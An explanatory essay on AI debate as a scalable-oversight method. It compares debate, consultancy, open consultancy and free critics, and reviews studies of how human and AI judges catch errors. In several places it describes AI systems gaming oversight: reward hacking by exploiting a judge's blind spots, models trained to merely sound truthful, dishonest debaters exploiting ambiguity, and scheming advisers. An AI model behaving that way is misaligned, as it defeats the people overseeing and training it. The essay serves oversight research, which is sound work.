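# Does AI Debate Need an Opposing Advocate to Expose Errors?

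## The question and the ways of checking an AI's answer

AI debate is a proposed way of checking the work of an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever is checking it. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge. The judge, also called an overseer, may be a person or a weaker AI model, and need not be able to work out the answer alone. Debate belongs to a research area called scalable oversight. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving an AI system good feedback on work that the person giving the feedback can neither do nor check.

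Most people in the field agree that such a judge needs some help. It is less clear that the help must come from an opponent, meaning a party that argues against the answer. A judge might do as well by reading carefully, questioning a single adviser, or asking for the opinion of a second AI system that is free to agree with the answer.

### Why a judge may miss the error

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others without being able to perform them, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Pointing out the flaw may not settle the matter, because the criticism can also be flawed.

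The same invented example illustrates all the methods below. An office asks an AI system, the proposer, for a function (a short piece of program code) that takes a new meeting-room booking and reports whether it clashes with an existing one. The proposer's code checks whether the new booking starts or ends during an existing one. It looks right and passes the obvious tests, but it fails when the new booking starts before an existing one and ends after it. If somebody has the room from 10:00 to 11:00, a request for 9:00 to 12:00 neither starts nor ends within that hour, so the function reports no clash.

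A judge reading the code can easily miss this error, because no single line is wrong and somebody has to think of the missing case. Once somebody names the two bookings, checking them takes a minute. Every method that helps the judge relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find, which is not true of all errors.

If the judge accepts the function and the office installs it, a room gets double-booked. A mistaken verdict matters more when the judge's verdicts also train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model so that it produces more of what human raters score highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model does the scoring. Both methods make the system more likely to repeat whatever the judge accepted, and over many rounds the proposer can learn the judge's blind spots instead of learning to program. Researchers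 call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors while its real performance stalls or falls. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about truthfulness. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

A judge can err by rewarding a wrong answer or by refusing a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argued in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error is worse for training, because it teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas the second only withholds a reward. That seems correct, but a judge who refused nearly everything would not teach the system much either, so both kinds of error need counting.

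### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a method for AI safety. Two AI agents compete in a zero-sum game. Each answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without covering everything else that could be said about the two holidays. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, agents trained to win against each other should end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues supported the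 claim with an analogy to complexity theory and a comparison with legal argument, but said that only experiments could show whether it holds for human judges.

This design is a method of training, so a system that has learned from debates can later answer questions without holding one. The agents choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same answer, so the second agent attacks the first one's answer only if it expects the attack to win. Many later experiments instead assign the sides, so the opponent must argue its side whether or not it expects to win. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI announcement that accompanied the paper, Amodei and Irving also listed ways the idea could fail. People might be poor judges even of simple disputes, or believe whatever they want to believe, and agents that debate use more computation than agents that just answer.

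### One bug, five ways of checking

For each method, it helps to ask what the judge sees and whose instructions or rewards favour mentioning the enclosing booking.

In direct review, the judge sees the office's request and the function, and nobody argues for or against it. If the judge does not think of the enclosing booking, nobody else will point it out. Terms vary between studies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline called direct question-answering, in which the judge model picks between two answers without help from the stronger model. This measures whether the judge can solve the problem itself, rather than whether it can check someone else's solution.

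Consultancy gives the judge one adviser. In the form that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, the adviser is randomly assigned one of two answers to defend, and so argues for the wrong one half the time. In the calendar example, a coin toss decides whether the adviser must argue that the function works or that it is faulty. The judge sees the function, hears the case and can ask questions. An adviser assigned "faulty" has every reason to present the 9:00 to 12:00 request, but one assigned "works" has every reason to keep quiet about it, and nobody else is there to bring it up. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, deliberately including the dishonesty that ordinary training might produce. Beating consultancy is therefore a fairly low bar, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 study.

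In open consultancy, which Roger (2024) proposed as a better baseline, the AI chooses the answer it defends. In the version most relevant here, the proposer writes the function and then argues for it, and the judge sees both the code and the defence. Roger's reason for trusting this is that an AI trained to be convincing will tend to pick the true answer where it is easier to argue for than a false one. For the calendar, that would mean repairing the function before presenting it. But if the proposer never noticed the problem, it would defend the function sincerely, and the judge would hear nothing about enclosing bookings. Roger also observed that ordinary RLHF already looks much like open consultancy.

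In the one-critique method, a second AI system, the critic, reads the function and writes a single comment, and the judge sees both. The critic's incentive to mention the bug depends on its instructions and reward. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree freely, so it had a reason to raise the bug if it found one but no instruction to raise anything otherwise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tied the critic's reward to the proposer's failure. The judge model votes eight times on each answer. The proposer receives a reward of *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. This gives the critic a strong incentive to mention the enclosing booking, but an equally strong incentive to find fault with a function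 that works.

In debate with rebuttals, the parties answer each other and the judge reads the whole exchange. Suppose the opponent raises the 9:00 to 12:00 request and the proposer replies that the booking form offers only one-hour slots, so nobody can make such a request. If that is true, the objection fails. If it is false and the opponent has another turn, the opponent can quote the line of the form that accepts a booking of any length. Replies can also protect correct code. If an opponent claims that a correct function reports a clash between back-to-back meetings, the proposer can point to the line that prevents it. Formats differ in who speaks last and who picks the sides. In open debate, as Kenton and colleagues named it in 2024, one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must defend the opposite one.

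### What an opposing advocate combines

Adding an opposing advocate introduces four things: a second look at the answer, a duty to object, a reward for objecting, and a right of reply. An experiment that compares debate with direct review changes all or nearly all of them at once, so it cannot show which one mattered. Whether an opponent is needed is a different question for each of the four.

A friendly colleague can provide a second look, because its value depends on whether someone else can see errors that the judge misses, not on hostility. For example, another system reading the calendar function may think of the enclosing booking when the judge did not.

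A system instructed to argue against the function may keep looking for faults after a neutral reader would have approved it. Whether that instruction is worth giving depends on how many real faults the extra search finds and how many false ones it reports. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues wrote both neutral and adversarial instructions for their critic. An "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm a correct solution. An "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it could find no error, to direct the judge to the part most in need of attention instead of conceding.

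A reward for objecting works through what a system learns over many rounds or what a person expects to be paid, so a single prompted conversation provides little evidence about its effects. The reward can also conflict with the critic's duty. The critic with the "Honest Broker" prompt still earned 1 − *r*, so it was told to be fair but rewarded for being unfair. Whether an opponent is needed in this sense depends on how critics come to behave under different rewards.

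Testing the right of reply means comparing a judge who has read only the objection with a judge who has also read the answer to it. The objection alone may provide all the benefit, in which case further turns only take up time. Or the judge may be unable to tell a sound objection from an unsound one until somebody contests it.

An opponent is helpful if the judge makes fewer mistakes with one than without, but it is needed only if no arrangement without an opponent does as well with similar effort. Suppose a judge working alone accepts the calendar function, but no longer accepts it after hearing from an opponent. The opponent helped, but if a critic that was free to agree would have found the same bug, the judge needed a critic and not an opponent. Showing that an opponent is needed therefore requires comparing it with the best alternative. The answer can also depend on the judge, since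 an experienced programmer might need nobody.

The word "debate" has a second use in AI research. As Elasky and colleagues noted, some "multi-agent debate" methods have several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote, to get better answers. Three models might discuss the calendar function and vote two to one that it works. There is no weaker judge to persuade, and a model is not penalized for being outvoted. Results from these methods are evidence about whether several models together reason better than one, and only indirectly about whether a judge needs an opposing advocate.

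### How to score a judge

Suppose a judge rules on 100 functions, of which 80 work and 20 are faulty. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a false rejection is a right answer that the judge rejects. As rates, they are shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers respectively. Three imaginary judges show why researchers want more than accuracy:

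| Judge | Working functions accepted | Faulty functions accepted | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.44 | undefined |
| Reads with some care | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 40% | 15% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0 |

The first two judges have the same accuracy, though the first never catches a bug.

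Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the two kinds of answer separately. For each kind, F1 is twice the number of correct calls, divided by that doubled number plus the false alarms and the misses. The careful judge correctly rejected 12 faulty functions and accepted 68 working ones, but it also rejected 12 working functions and accepted 8 faulty ones. F1 is therefore 24 / (24 + 12 + 8), or 0.55, for faulty functions and 136 / (136 + 8 + 12), or 0.87, for working ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.71. Elasky and colleagues chose it because accuracy favours judges that default to one verdict.

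The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts in one formula. TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of right answers it rejected. The four words under the root stand for the total numbers of accepted, right, wrong, and rejected answers.

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \cdot \text{right} \cdot \text{wrong} \cdot \text{rejected}}}$$

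The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, through 0, where the verdicts carry no information, to 1. The careful judge gets (68 × 12 − 8 × 12) / √(76 × 80 × 20 × 24) = 720 / 1,708, or 0.42. For the judge who accepts everything, the denominator is zero, so there is no score. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommended the measure because a high value requires good results in all four counts. It also has a fixed baseline of 0 for guessing. Macro-F1 has no such baseline, so the coin-tosser's 0.45 can look respectable even though it came from guessing.

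In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, because it means the judge's verdicts agree less with the truth. They used "accuracy" to mean the share of the proposer's answers that are right. A training method can raise one measure while lowering the other.

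## Debate compared with a single adviser and with unaided judgement

Most early experiments on debate used reading comprehension because it offers a simple way to make the judge weaker than the debaters, who read a story that the judge does not. They usually drew on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A judge who has seen only the question and two possible answers is mostly guessing, so almost anything the debaters reveal about the story is useful.

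### When the judge cannot read the text

In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who had not read the whole text chose between them. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but passages that people had picked out of the text did. *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

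Michael and colleagues found the first clear gain from debate in 2023. Skilled human debaters argued about a story that they could quote but the judge could not read. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. The gain seems to have depended on the debaters' skill, because debate was ineffective when GPT-4 replaced them.

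In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AIs helped judges answer questions about a story they could not read. The judges saw only the debate, in which a tool marked whether each quotation really came from the text. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but as a lone consultant became more persuasive, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate. This difference between debate and consultancy matters for training.

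The gain of 28 points over unaided judgement is weaker evidence for an opposing advocate than it appears, because judges in the debate condition also saw pieces of the story that the unaided judges did not. Kenton and colleagues pointed to two results from Khan's experiments that suggest these pieces account for much of the gain. Judges who received only the verified quotations did better than judges who received both quotations and arguments, and extra rounds of debate did not help. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with their selected passages.

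The opponent may still have helped by choosing what to quote. A consultant defending the wrong answer has no reason to quote the sentence that refutes it, but an opposing debater does. Opposition would then be useful for showing the judge evidence, even if the arguing itself adds little. The benefit should therefore shrink when the judge can already see that evidence.

### When the judge can see what the debaters see

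The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is the broadest test of that prediction. It covered nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In five text-only tasks, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The ninth task used questions with images that everyone could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

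When they couldn't see the article, the three stronger judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy or on their own. Gemma 7B did no better after a debate than on its own. All four did best when the researchers gave them the article to read, so even a weak judge did better reading the evidence than hearing two stronger models argue about it.

On text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over unaided judgement mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 100). For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The image questions showed no clear difference either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues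 regarded GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, since Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Based on those two judges, debate helped a little or not at all. The calendar function belongs with these tasks because the judge can read all of its code.

The same study tested whether giving debaters a chance to reply to each other helps judges, using models with no debate training. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. Having the debaters write in turn rather than at the same time made no significant difference either, although the second speaker in a turn-based debate can answer the first speaker's closing argument and the first cannot answer back.

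Some failures had more to do with the judge than with the debaters. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about artificial logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge had failed to use this information. The other twelve were about questions designed to tempt models into common falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing a convenient interpretation.

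These logic failures count against the assumption that errors are easier to confirm than to find. An opposing advocate who finds a mistake cannot help a judge who does not recognise it. A more hopeful explanation is that the models had plenty of practice answering questions but very little judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected this and proposed training judges for the task. They also warned that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for false answers. A model that is better at lying could do better in a debate or a consultancy.

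### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Debate beat consultancy in nearly all these experiments, and many of the headline results rest on that comparison. But in standard consultancy a coin toss decides which side the adviser argues, so a judge who trusts the adviser completely is right only 50% of the time, however knowledgeable the adviser is. If the adviser instead chose its own side, and chose correctly on 90% of questions, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. That 40-point improvement would come entirely from the change in the rules, because the judge would be no better at evaluating arguments.

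To test whether an opponent helps in practice, debate should be compared with an adviser that chooses which answer to defend, since nobody who wanted an answer would assign the AI a side at random. In *Open consultancy*, Roger argued that such an adviser could outperform debate even if it were scheming against the judge, provided that developers trained it to be as convincing as possible.

One of Roger's examples uses an erratic judge. Suppose a true argument persuades this judge slightly more than a false one on average, but the judge's response to any particular argument varies a great deal. In a debate, the judge compares two arguments and the random variation decides almost every verdict, so accuracy stays near 50%. An adviser trained on many verdicts cannot predict the variation, so it earns the most reward by always arguing for the true answer, which does slightly better on average.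 In open consultancy as Roger defined it, the final answer is the one the adviser chose, and the judge's verdicts serve only to train the adviser. Open consultancy would therefore be right every time.

In a second example, the judge reads only Spanish and can evaluate only the few texts in that language. In a debate, the judge gets the right answer on those texts and guesses on the rest. A single adviser who doesn't know which languages the judge reads must allow for the judge being able to evaluate any text, so it does best by choosing the true side every time.

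Roger also pointed out that an adviser with an assigned side has no reason to work through a long calculation honestly, since the result may go against it, whereas an adviser that can do the calculation before committing to an answer has good reason to.

All of this assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood when the judge hears only one side, and that hearing both sides together doesn't make the true argument more convincing. Roger called the second assumption somewhat unrealistic, and a scalable-oversight researcher attacked it in the discussion under the post. An AI could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw either one alone might accept it. A judge who sees both knows that one must be wrong, and each side has a reason to show where the other made a mistake. In a debate, the two sides' chances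 of winning must add up to 1, but a judge who hears only one side could find either argument 90% convincing, so a skilled schemer would lose little by choosing the false one.

Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, because interactions between arguments often matter. He considered it an open empirical question when and on which tasks that starts to happen.

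Another participant in the discussion, who had run consultancy experiments, defended the coin toss on different grounds. The experiments were meant to measure how much useful information a method gives the judge. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, which leaves little room for any method to show an improvement. Starting every method at 50% makes its contribution easier to see. On this view, the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the AI also picks its preferred answer. Roger accepted that debate used for training would share the advantage he had claimed for open consultancy.

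### When the adviser chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate in 2024 by reusing their existing consultancies rather than training advisers as Roger had proposed. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned side matched the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. In the debates, they labelled the debater assigned Gemini's preferred answer the protagonist. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text-only questions without one and 71% of the image questions.

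Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the adviser, and were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. An opponent made judges more sceptical, so they caught many more of the protagonist's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Overall, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than with an opponent on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

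Much of this follows from arithmetic. If the adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions, a judge who always agrees with it scores 84. If an opponent then talks the judge out of 10% of the right answers, the judge loses 8.4 correct verdicts, and the opponent has to expose more than half of the 16 wrong answers to make up the loss. With the same 10% rate, the opponent has to expose about a quarter of the wrong answers when the adviser is right 71% of the time, and nine-tenths of them when it is right 90% of the time. A better adviser therefore makes opposition look worse by this measure, even if the opponent is just as good at finding errors.

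For an office that only wants a working calendar, overall accuracy may be the right measure, and a good adviser may be enough. False acceptances do more harm in training, so Kenton and colleagues considered open debate the safer source of training signals, even though it was no more accurate. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model. The opposing debater also had to argue against the protagonist every time, including in the 84% of cases where the protagonist was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested that debaters might do better if they were free to agree.

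Human judges show a similar pattern. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Hardly any would have known the answers, and they could not consult outside sources. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before starting the conversation.

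People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for people who did not. The study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments, and both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's answer. But the arguments did reduce how far people moved toward that answer. By the end of the conversation, people without the two arguments had raised their odds on the model's answer about fivefold on average, and people with them about threefold. The group with both arguments was more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues did not find a matching loss on the questions it got right.

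The result for wrong answers is exploratory, because Recchia and colleagues did not plan that test before seeing the data. Participants who saw both arguments also gave probabilities that matched the truth less well, because they trusted the model less, and trusting a model that is right three times in four is a reasonably good policy. Still, the study isolates one part of what an opposing advocate does, which is to state the case for the other answer. Both arguments came from the same model, neither replied to the other, and nobody was rewarded for winning, so stating that case may be enough to expose errors.

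More time and better sources did not remove the problem. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They got 73% of the questions right, against 74% for those without the list. In both groups, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. The list was not an argument against the answer, so the study leaves open whether an opponent would have done better. It does show that people who have read an adviser's answer can still believe it after 20 minutes of research, even when it is wrong.

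### Judges who already have an opinion

The QuALITY experiments used judges with no reason to prefer one answer. Outside the laboratory, judges often already hold a view, and an opposing advocate might correct it or just irritate them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims*. They asked people with mainstream views and people with sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, debate beat consultancy by about 10 percentage points. People with mainstream views improved most, but some sceptics also moved towards the accurate answer.

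For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that people know less about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will find the false statement plausible.

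Each human judge picked a statement, gave a confidence score, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each was assigned a side and had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, to test whether the correction carried over. The table's counts of judges who changed their answers were calculated from the published percentages.

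| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 | 57 to 73 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53 to 57 |

The improvement with debate on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests), but there was no significant change with consultancy.

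How the judges changed their minds is more informative than the totals. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up (11%). In the consultancy group, 44% of the judges who began with the right answer switched, as did 41% of those who began with the wrong one. Judges would switch at similar rates if they followed an adviser whose side was unrelated to the truth. The consultancy judges also became much more confident.

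That rise in confidence is worrying because one-sided argument by AI has become very effective. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result measures whether people ended up with true beliefs, but together with the consultancy group's results, they suggest that a judge's growing confidence is poor evidence that a lone adviser is right.

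The case for debate over consultancy in this experiment is weaker than the two headline results suggest. Carro and colleagues compared each group with its own starting point and report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A significant improvement in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a difference in final accuracy of 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24. Comparing the change in each group's accuracy gives a larger difference of 18.8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36.

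The second comparison favours debate, but the debate group also started about 10 points lower. Some of that gap reflects who was in the groups: 60% of the judges in the consultancy group held the correct general belief about their subject, compared with 51% in the debate group. A group that starts below 50% on two-choice questions can also improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. Guessing can't fully explain the improvement, because it would not account for how few judges in the debate group abandoned correct answers. But 53 right answers out of 92 is close to half, and pure guessing would land at least that far from half, in either direction, about one time in six.

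The claim that the benefit carries over to related questions has much weaker support. The group tested on a different question ended at 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues inferred transfer because this group ended almost level with the group tested on the same question. But the confidence interval for the difference between those groups runs from −15 to +13.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a large loss and is weak evidence for or against transfer.

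### Several judges instead of one

Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study scored highest when their votes were combined. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were significant (p = 0.028). The researchers formed the groups afterwards, sorting 216 people who had already judged debates in the other experiments into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate, so no actual panels voted.

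Voting would have made the improvement look bigger even if it didn't help anyone judge a debate. If three people decide independently and each is right 41.3% of the time, their majority is right about 37% of the time. If each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right about 61% of the time. A 16-point improvement in individual accuracy becomes a 24-point improvement in majority accuracy, because a majority is right less often than its members when they are usually wrong and more often when they are usually right. The real groups had different starting figures and their members were not fully independent, but the effect works in the same direction.

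Weighting votes by confidence relies on confident people being right more often, and after a debate they were. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of judges were right, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Voting might also make consultancy more accurate, since three judges who each heard a different consultant might cancel out one another's errors. The study did not test this, so it does not show that panels need debates.

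In one experiment, group discussion did not improve accuracy. Small groups of people discussed the question for up to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their confidence rose by about five points.

### Why AI judges gained less

AI judges matter because human judges are too slow and expensive to supply all the verdicts that training needs. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but not significantly (p = 0.068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that also judged consultancies, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Its final accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy, so adding an opponent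 neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt this judge.

Small open models did badly as judges because they favoured whichever argument came first, which has little to do with the merits of debate. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 83.3% of debates that opened with the case for the true statement, and in 42.4% when the same case came second. A trial that averages over both orders then shows a loss from debate that is partly due to this order bias. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had also found that judges often preferred one position, and more so in debates than in other formats.

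The researchers also tried to give AI judges a prior opinion by writing a true or false general belief into their instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to push judges further towards the belief they had been given. Judges with a true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and those with a false one went from 13.1% to 8.1%. Neither shift was significant by itself, but most of the multi-judge experiments with the same model showed the same pattern. A lone consultant had the opposite effect. Judges with a true belief fell from 92% to 75%, and those with a false one rose from 11% to 21%.

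One possible explanation is that a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, so a stubborn judge can accept that argument and ignore the other. A consultant who argues only the other side doesn't give the judge that option. If this is right, an opposing advocate may help judges keep their mistaken beliefs as well as their sound ones. The pattern did not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates. The instructions also told models to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions rather than how it weighs evidence.

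Larger panels of AI judges gave no reliable improvement over small ones. Three or seven copies of one model share its blind spots, and copies in the minority tended to give way to the majority during discussion, whether or not it was right. Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

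Carro and colleagues suggested that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain much of the difference between their human and AI judges. The larger models had probably been trained on most of the facts and started at around 85% or higher, while the people knew little about the subjects and could not look anything up. Nobody hid a document from them, but in practice they still depended on the debaters for evidence, as judges had with the QuALITY stories. The suggestion also fits what Elasky and colleagues reported for a different set of tasks, that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

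## A critic that is free to agree

In most of the experiments above, the second party had to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. A critic that is free to agree can approve an answer if it finds no error. If judges do as well with one such critique as with a full debate, then the benefit comes from having a second party check the answer, and requiring objections and allowing replies add little.

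### Critics that helped people find flaws

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One model had summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. People looking for flaws found about 50% more when they could read the model's critiques. The researchers had asked people to write some misleading summaries, and the critiques helped readers find the intended flaw in these 50% more often. Most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came directly from the model's critiques.

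This critic had to name a flaw even in a perfect summary, so it was not free to agree. To compensate, the researchers trained the same model to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was valid. Either estimate could screen out empty objections. The main result is about finding flaws, but a judge also has to decide when an answer is good enough to accept.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to keep only bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. The rating instructions favoured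 accurate, concise and thorough critiques, so the critic's reward depended on making useful objections, not on defeating the proposer.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even ChatGPT without the special training caught more bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries.

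The critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more imaginary ones and more trivial complaints. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. The people helped mostly by removing bad objections, as one would expect if errors are easier to confirm than to find. But most of the training examples contained a planted bug, so CriticGPT got little training in approving good code.

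### How much an objection tells the judge

When a critic is free to agree, the fact that it objects is evidence that the answer is wrong, even before the judge reads the objection. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a free critic objects to 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. An opposing advocate objects to all 1,000, so its objecting is not evidence of an error.

| What the judge hears | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that the answer is wrong |
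|---|---|---|---|
| Free critic objects | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Free critic agrees | 60 | 640 | 9% |
| Advocate objects | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The 47% comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the objections to wrong answers by all the objections:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.14}{0.30} \approx 0.47$$

The chance of error stays at 20% after the judge hears that the advocate objects. The advocate can help only by saying something the judge can check.

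An objection from the free critic shouldn't be enough to reject an answer either. A judge who rejected every answer the critic objected to would catch 140 errors but also reject 160 right answers. The judge would reach 780 correct verdicts, fewer than the 800 from accepting every answer.

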